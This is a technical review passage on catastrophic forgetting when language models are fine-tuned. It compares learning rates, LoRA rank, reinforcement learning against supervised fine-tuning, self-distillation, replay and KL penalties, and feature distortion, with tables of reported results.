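Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested low learning rates on two specialised tasks, MedCalc (medical calculations based on a patient note) and ESCI (judging how well a product matches a search). A rate of 0.000001 usually preserved much more general ability than the higher rates and gave similar performance on the new task. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting had used rates 5 to 20 times as high. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also reported large drops in Llama-3.1-8B's earlier abilities at higher learning rates.

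Lin, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on forgetting under certain assumptions. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new task by Δ, the rise in the old loss is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. So even on this theory, a very low learning rate doesn't guarantee that the model forgets nothing.

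The safe learning rate also depends on how many tokens in the answers the model assigns low probability. For a fixed tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of these tokens per example. With a quarter as many, the step could be twice as large. This fits the results on ESCI, where a rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when the answers contained only the label, without written reasoning.

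Their comparison with LoRA is much less useful. They trained models with both methods on MedCalc at a learning rate of 0.000001, and standard fine-tuning averaged 53.4% over three models, while LoRA averaged 18.1%. LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so this mostly shows that the rate was too low for LoRA. LoRA's general score on Gemma3-4B was also only 12.4%, compared with 67.3% for standard fine-tuning, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

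Low learning rates work less well when the model has to learn many new facts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models trained on questions about 200 invented authors. FINCH is the researchers' own method. The table shows accuracy on the new facts and the average change, in percentage points, on four general tests.

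| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0.0 | 52.8% | 0.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A small fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models learned at most about half as much. This doesn't contradict Rofin and colleagues, who compared models that had reached the same loss. In this experiment, LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning at its usual learning rate and forgot somewhat less.

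FINCH changes the learning rate during training according to the current loss:

learning rate = κ / √loss

where κ is a constant that the user chooses. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice that rate. In practice, Prashant and colleagues use a moving average of the loss and put an upper limit on the rate. The rule comes from their proof that the forgetting in a small step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. It keeps early steps small, when the model is far from its target, and allows larger steps later.

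Across two models and three kinds of data, scores on the general tests fell by a total of 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH. After Qwen3-4B learned the invented facts, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 2.6 with FINCH. The proof covers plain gradient descent and gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't explain the whole improvement with AdamW. But the results show that the timing of large steps matters as well as their size.

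### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The same learning rate can harm one base model more than another. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on several tests of general ability. It did no better than the tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

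For each checkpoint, they had chosen the learning rate that performed best on the fine-tuning task. A lower rate might have preserved more of the model's general ability but taught it less of the task. They did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it isn't an inevitable result of training on that much text. A larger model may need more tokens before the problem appears.

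For a more controlled test, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Past a certain point, this extra damage outweighed the improvement from longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern, and the turning point came after less pretraining when the weights changed more.

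Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a simple linear network that learns features in order of strength. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the pretraining loss, but it also gives noise one more feature to disturb. If the network has d dimensions and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning the feature changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can then lower the loss by as much as 3. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06, because the noise adds more loss than the feature removes. Since the network learns weak features last, longer pretraining eventually makes the noisy model worse.

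Rofin and colleagues offer a different explanation based on sharpness. Along a direction of curvature h, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step. A rate of 0.02 is unstable where the curvature is above 100, so it keeps the model out of such regions. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pretraining, which lets the model settle into sharper regions where later changes do more damage. They train language models with more complicated optimizers, so the exact threshold may not apply.

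To estimate sharpness in large models, Rofin and colleagues added a little noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B were useful test cases because their developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period, then rose steeply as the rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates suddenly increased at the same stage of pretraining.

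The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate made the models sharper, but a direct test didn't confirm it. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect the run was too short or that changing the pretraining data affected the result, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

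Springer and colleagues' results with small models make it less likely that the final learning rate is the whole explanation. The rate fell to zero for every model, yet those trained on more tokens were still easier to damage. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of training on more tokens.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that developers of base models could try to prevent the problem by shortening the period in which the learning rate falls or by using an optimizer that avoids sharp regions. People who only fine-tune a finished model can still lower their learning rate, since a rate that was safe for an earlier checkpoint may be too high for the final one.

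### When rank still matters

The effects of rank and learning rate are easy to confuse because they can be similar. In Biderman and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. But the rank 64 and rank 256 models retained almost the same ability after 16 epochs. The rank 256 model was trained at half the learning rate because higher rates made its training unstable, and this may have offset the effect of its greater rank. Liu and colleagues found that their rank 64 model forgot more than their rank 256 model. They attribute this mainly to the lower learning rate they had to use for rank 256, because training at that rank failed at the highest rate.

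Liu and colleagues compared ranks 4 to 128 at several learning rates on GPT-2 and found that higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. A low rank therefore doesn't protect a model better than a suitable learning rate does, and it can prevent the model from learning a difficult task. After training on Tülu-v2-mix, rank 16 was enough for good conversation but fell well short in programming.

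A low rank is still a useful precaution when a developer can't measure forgetting or plans to train for a long time. After six epochs on Tülu-v2-mix, retained ability fell as rank rose, from 0.657 at rank 16 to 0.647 at rank 64 and 0.629 at rank 256. After two epochs, the three models had differed by only 0.004.

Rank can also affect which abilities a model loses. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 academic subjects. Forgetting depended more on rank than on anything else they tested. At low ranks it was fairly even across subjects, while at high ranks it depended on how close a subject was to medicine. But they completed only one check of medical accuracy, at rank 16, so they haven't yet shown that training at higher ranks causes more forgetting for the same gain in medical knowledge.

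## Forgetting and the source of the training text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains a model on answers that people or other models wrote. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, and caused much less forgetting in several recent comparisons. Some researchers concluded that the source of the text explains the difference. Others have since found that SFT causes little forgetting in some of the same experiments if the learning rate is lower, or if training also penalises changes in the model's predictions.

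### Training on a model's own answers

Researchers call a model's probabilities over possible answers its policy. Training is on-policy when the model in training has just written the text, and off-policy when the text comes from people or other models. For a prompt x and an answer y, the two losses are

- SFT: −log p(y | x), averaged over answers from an outside source
- reinforcement learning: −A(x, y) · log p(y | x), averaged over the model's own answers

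The advantage A measures how much higher an answer's reward is than the rewards of the model's other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only answers the model already gives at least occasionally, while SFT can push it towards an answer it would almost never have given.

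KL divergence, which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues calculated token by token, can also measure how far training has moved a model. Its value depends on which model comes first, because KL(base‖tuned) weights each possible output by the base model's probability for it, while KL(tuned‖base) uses the tuned model's probability.

Suppose the base model continues "Tiramisu is" with "made" half the time and "prepared" the other half. If tuning changes the probabilities to 99% and 1%, KL(base‖tuned) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or 1.61.

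| Tuned model's probabilities | KL(base‖tuned) | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The order of the two models in the divergence matters when the changes are large. With the base model first, the divergence is especially large when the tuned model almost never produces something the base model often produced.

### RL's Razor

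In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it finds solutions close to the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They added no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

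One study trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning a new task and retaining older abilities. As performance on the new task improved, scores on six older tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task that took little enough compute to allow about 500 runs per method. They first trained a small network to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For each handwritten digit, the network output a digit, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit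 1, an arbitrary choice among many correct ones.

For both methods, forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL(base‖tuned) on the new task. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96 in the toy task, and the fit for the language models was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting less well in the toy task, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

In a more direct test on the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues made SFT labels that were always correct but stayed as close as possible to the base network's output probabilities. If the network gave an even image probabilities of 0.3 for "0", 0.2 for "4" and 0.1 for "8", the new labels would be 0 half the time, 4 a third of the time and 8 a sixth of the time. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate such labels for open-ended language tasks,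 but SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning might stay close to the base model. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer in one wording 40% of the time and in another wording 10% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 50%. Keeping only its correct answers gives the two wordings probabilities of 80% and 20%. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(tuned‖base), at log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If a dataset contains only the second wording, a model that copies it perfectly has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

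Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in using wrong answers as negative examples. On the chemistry task, the researchers tried an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. An off-policy method with negative examples behaved much like SFT. These results are good evidence that training on the model's own text matters more than using negative examples.

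### A weaker link between divergence and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion weights. They ran SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. Losses are averaged over tests of other abilities, and a negative loss is an improvement.

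| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
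| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Their version of GRPO included a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which could have explained the result. But removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on precise instructions.

The text also had to be fairly recent. Training on correct answers that the model had written before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy than it did with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Generating text once per epoch takes less compute than generating it at every step, so this may be a practical compromise.

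Chen, Razin and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation in which the ideal distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT minimises KL(ideal‖model), while reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖ideal). When the model had only one peak, reinforcement learning lost more of the overlap with the old peak than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64), because it moved the single peak to the new task. When the model had two peaks, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough away.

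KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments than in those of Shenfeld and colleagues. Across all models, tasks and methods, the correlation was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO had both low divergence and little forgetting, but among kinds of SFT, higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge, SFT on the larger model's answers led to a higher divergence than SFT on its own earlier answers (48.4 versus 39.3) but a smaller loss (28.9 points versus 34.6).

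Pooling the tasks may have lowered the correlation. In the two smallest models, SFT produced divergences of about 850 to 1,250 in most arithmetic runs and 3 to 61 on the other tasks, although the losses were similar in size. Divergence might still predict forgetting reasonably well within a single task.

### Attention heads after both kinds of training

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning after training on science questions. They searched each model for a set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, could switch the model's answer. In the runs that learned the task best, SFT kept 59.0% of the base model's set after two epochs, and reinforcement learning kept 72.5%.

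These percentages need to be compared with chance, because the base model's set contained 297 heads, just over half of the total. In a separate comparison, the SFT model's set of about 265 heads included 52% of the base set, while a random choice of 265 heads would include 46%. The reinforcement learning model's set included 68%, compared with 51% by chance. Reinforcement learning still has a clear advantage, but SFT's overlap was only a little better than chance, so it is doubtful that the method identified a stable set of heads.

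The model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. This doesn't directly contradict RL's Razor, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from the old tasks, not the new one. It is still surprising, because larger changes on the old tasks should do more damage there. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so their comparison shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after SFT in one model.

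### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld and other colleagues introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in 2026. It uses ordinary example answers but trains on-policy, and it needs no reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the prompt together with the example answer.
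3. The teacher predicts the next token at every position in the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's predictions, made without the example, towards the teacher's.

For an example answer y* and a student answer ŷ, the loss is

Σₜ KL(p_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ₍earlier₎) ‖ p_student(· | x, ŷ₍earlier₎))

After each step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, for example 1%. A model that has just read a good answer can often use the answer's content while keeping its own phrasing, so the student should need smaller changes to match the teacher's predictions than to match the example itself.

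Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that this method works poorly when the subject is new to the model, because the student's early answers are often wrong and the teacher's predictions partway through a wrong answer may be poor guidance. Their alternative uses the same kind of teacher but has it predict each token of the example answer, so the student generates no text during training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

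| Method | Tool use | Average of five older tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.0 | 64.4 |
| SFT | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| SDFT | 55.7 | 61.7 |
| Teacher predictions on the example answer | 66.3 | 59.7 |

In this model, the teacher's predictions helped learning even on text the student had not written, but only training on the student's own text noticeably reduced forgetting. The evidence against SDFT is less convincing for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its tool-use score fell from 52.6 to 35.1 even though it was trained on that task, so SDFT was probably run with unsuitable settings.

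### Gentler settings for supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute the idea that off-policy text causes the forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they reran parts of the earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches for SFT. On ToolUse, a test of choosing software tools and their inputs, SFT with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 41.2 to 67.4, but lowered its average on six older tests from 65.0 to 54.3. With a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, the ToolUse score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and the average on the older tests was 9.27 points higher.

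They also changed only the learning rate and batch size in four of the comparisons by Chen, Razin and colleagues. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks.

| Model and new task | Original SFT settings | Gentler SFT settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, precise instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
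| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, precise instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting attributed to off-policy text disappeared in the 8-billion-weight model, but GRPO kept a modest advantage in the smaller model. Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that their model learned too little, but they used batches of 64 or 128. Batches of 16 allow eight times as many steps per epoch as batches of 128, which may be why the models trained with them still learned the task at a lower rate.

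*Retaining by Doing* lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for its larger models, but the released training script uses 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues followed the script and reproduced severe forgetting, so the original experiments probably used the script's rate.

For a fairer comparison with SDFT, they chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on nine older abilities. This gives equal weight to learning and retention. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points, were:

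| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: forgotten | SDFT: gain | SDFT: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT nearly matched SDFT on Science and ToolUse, but on the bar exam it learned less and forgot more. The difference on the bar exam was larger when the researchers allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, with the best SFT run gaining 7.3 points and SDFT gaining 18.5. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also did better with SDFT on this task. On-policy training therefore seems to have an advantage for some tasks, though others don't need it.

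SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but developers still need to measure forgetting when they use it. When Joshi and colleagues chose SDFT's settings by the bar exam score alone, the score rose by another 0.1 points and forgetting rose by 3.1. When they chose the settings for SFT on Science by its task score alone, the score rose by 2.2 points and forgetting rose by 7.1. SDFT takes about 1.9 times as long to train because the student model has to generate answers, so a developer could use the same computing time to try more SFT settings.

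Most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write something. At the highest learning rate, scores for programming, mathematics, following precise instructions and safety fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and method. Scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8 points. In the bar exam training selected above, SFT lowered the mathematics score from 72.3 to 52.9, while the general knowledge score barely moved from 71.8. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning can make an ability harder to use without erasing it, though multiple-choice versions of the same mathematics problems would be a better test.

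The size of the weight change did not predict severe forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured this change in several ways during training, along with the loss on the new task, and saw no noticeable difference between harmful and harmless runs. They don't report trying KL divergence on the new task, which would be an obvious candidate after RL's Razor. Testing a few old abilities did work. Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as tests of all nine abilities.

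Joshi and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute over RL's Razor, because they didn't rerun its comparison with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batches as small as 16, a range that includes the gentler ToolUse settings, and still found a clear advantage for reinforcement learning, though on a smaller Qwen model. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT paper reported, and they don't know why.

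### Replay and penalties on divergence

Developers can also keep an off-policy dataset and add something to the loss that preserves old behaviour. Replay mixes in text like that used in pretraining. A KL penalty charges the model for changing its predictions, so that the total loss becomes

L_total = L_new + β · KL(tuned‖base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested both with LoRA on Qwen 2.5 instruct models. They trained on 1,000 examples at a time from five tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Although the adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models, plain LoRA tuning lowered the average score on six general tests by 15.4 points. The 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the untuned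 1.5-billion-weight model.

For replay they used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, since the original pretraining data weren't available. These are averages over the four model sizes:

| Replay examples per new example | β | Points forgotten | Gain on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
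| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The gains look small because the score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and the untuned models already scored around 81. Replay and a weak penalty together removed most of the forgetting without impairing learning. A stronger penalty removed all the forgetting but reduced the gain.

With LoRA, the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because the program can get the base model's predictions by switching off the adapter. Adding one replay example for each new example roughly doubles the training computation. Forgetting grew with model size in the plain runs, but Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate from early tests on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for all four sizes. It may have been too high for the larger models.

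These results support part of the argument in RL's Razor. Limiting KL divergence on the new prompts prevented nearly all the forgetting, even though the training answers came from outside the model.

### Replay text from the model itself

A language model can write its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial and the first lines of a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on the passages it had generated. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

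The replay loss made a large difference. A KL penalty worked equally well on the model's own text and on pretraining text from Olmo 3, a different model. Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because it taught the model another unfamiliar distribution. On self-generated text the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of a single sampled token.

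Riemer and colleagues had different results on both points. Next-token training on substitute web text helped their models considerably, and self-generated text made no meaningful difference because it wasn't varied enough. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Marek and colleagues generated text without a prompt, which may have made it more varied. A KL penalty on the replay text seems the safer choice when a developer doesn't know what the pretraining data contained.

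Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which is probably too low for LoRA. The low rate could explain why LoRA learned less, but not why it forgot more.

A fixed penalty has a disadvantage when the new task requires large changes, because it keeps pulling the model back towards its starting predictions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a target that moves with the model. They first fine-tune one copy in the usual way, then train a second copy towards

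q = (1 − α) · p_current + α · p_SFT

and recalculate q after each round. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the fine-tuned copy gives it 0.9 and α is 0.1, the next target is 0.27. They report that ordinary SFT degraded older abilities by more than 53% on two tasks, while their method kept the loss under 5%. But their own proof shows that, if each round matched its target exactly, the model would eventually make the same predictions as the fine-tuned copy. The benefit must therefore come from stopping earlier, from imperfect matching, or from different behaviour on prompts outside the training data.

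### When a model has no room left

Replay can't fully prevent forgetting if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as a KL penalty kept its predictions close to the original ones. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight either learned too little Spanish with a strong penalty or lost English with a weak one.

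This may also help explain why longer pretraining made small models easier to damage in the experiments by Springer and colleagues. It probably matters most for small models with very long pretraining, and Marek and colleagues mostly trained models with 46 million weights or fewer. Lack of room can't explain the losses in the Llama-3.1-8B comparison on general knowledge, because a lower learning rate and smaller batches removed the forgetting even though the model learned more.

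## Answers to prompts unlike the fine-tuning data

Work on image classification suggests that full fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs than training only its last layer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained image models a new output layer, then trained either the whole network or only that layer. Training only the new layer left the model's pretrained features (the numbers the output layer takes as input) unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy of each method.

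| What they trained | Images like the training images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The unfamiliar images showed the same categories in a different form, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. Full fine-tuning still beat frozen features in the two tests whose images closely resembled the training images.

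### Feature distortion in a linear model

A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Its output is

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features and v is the new output layer. The true answer is x₁ + x₂. Both features start at 1, which is ideal, and v starts at 0.5. The only training input is (1, 0), whose answer is 1.

With b₁ and b₂ frozen, training raises v to 1. The model then also correctly outputs 1 for the input (0, 1), which was not in its training data.

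If everything can change, a small gradient step with learning rate η makes these changes:

- v rises by 2η(1 − vb₁)b₁
- b₁ rises by 2η(1 − vb₁)v
- b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is zero in the training input

These steps leave v² − b₁² at its starting value, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, and these two conditions give v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20. The model's output is then correct for the training input but is 0.83 for (0, 1). Training has stretched one feature and left the other unchanged, so no single value of v is right for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

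A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes very small steps. Stopping early doesn't help either, because v never exceeds 0.83 during training. In the image experiments, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on unfamiliar images, even when the researchers used those images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, while frozen features reached 67.1%.

The argument depends above all on the pretrained features already being good for both kinds of input. If b₂ had started at 1.2, the frozen model would output 1.2 for (0, 1), while the fully trained one would output 0.83 × 1.2, or 1.00. Full training does better here by luck, but the example shows that freezing preserves flaws as well as strengths. The proof also assumes a linear network, training inputs that leave some directions unseen, and an output layer that starts far from the right one. If v had started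 at 0.9, full training would have brought it to 0.95 instead of 0.83. This is why it works well to train the output layer first, since the features then need little change.

Measurements on real networks only partly support the mechanism. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The features moved more for familiar images, as predicted, but in the linear model the unseen feature doesn't move at all.

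### LoRA does not freeze the features

Instruction tuning normally keeps the language model's pretrained output layer, which already gives sensible predictions. This makes it closer to v = 0.9 than to v = 0.5, so feature distortion should be a smaller problem than for a classifier with a new output layer. Freezing the features also sacrifices more performance, since Chen, Perin and colleagues' new output layer reproduced only part of Llama-2-chat's gain in mathematics.

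LoRA's update changes what each adapted layer computes, so it still changes the features, and it can do so even for inputs unlike the training data. In the linear model with v fixed at 0.5, a LoRA update adds B(a₁, a₂) to the features, with a scaling of 1. B starts at 0, a₁ at 1 and a₂ at 0.5. Fitting the training example requires raising b₁ to 2, which training B and a₁ achieves with B ≈ 0.79. But B also multiplies a₂, so b₂ rises to 1.39 and the answer for (0, 1) goes from 0.50 to 0.70. With a₂ at −0.5, the answer would fall to 0.30. Training b₁ and b₂ directly would have left it at 0.50. At higher ranks these random side effects partly average out, but the argument gives no reason to expect LoRA to do better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts.

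*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* offers a direct test by running its safety classifiers, which have 400 million weights, on three separately collected sets of prompts. Some of its models have a new output layer like those in the image experiments. WildJailbreak has artificial prompts, many of them disguised attacks, and ToxicChat has prompts from real users. For both, the table gives accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, so guessing would score 50%. OR-Bench has harmless prompts that look harmful, and the table gives the share that the models wrongly flagged. The encoder reads a prompt in both directions, while the decoder reads from left to right, as chat models do.

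| Model and output | WildJailbreak: LoRA / full | ToxicChat: LoRA / full | OR-Bench, flagged: LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | 63.8 / 69.6 | 79.1 / 82.4 | 37.9 / 27.1 |
| Decoder, new output layer | 54.5 / 56.5 | 75.4 / 77.1 | 61.7 / 53.3 |
| Decoder, one-word verdict | 55.7 / 57.7 | 76.8 / 77.8 | 66.0 / 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 69.0 / 68.7 | 84.5 / 86.3 | 29.1 / 34.2 |

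Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in most of these comparisons, including all six with a new output layer. If LoRA worked like frozen features, one would expect the opposite. But the table probably understates LoRA's performance, because the encoder's LoRA learning rate was four times the best one. This lowered its validation score by 3.4 points, while full fine-tuning's untuned rate lowered its score by only 0.2. With tuned rates, the two methods were equivalent on familiar prompts, but the unfamiliar prompts were not retested.

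Other choices mattered more, such as training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. This raised its WildJailbreak score by 11 to 13 points, although the reason came too late to affect the verdict. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions scored 77.7 on WildJailbreak and flagged 2.6% of the harmless prompts. Its one-word verdicts had scored lower than those of every small model on prompts like the small models' training data.

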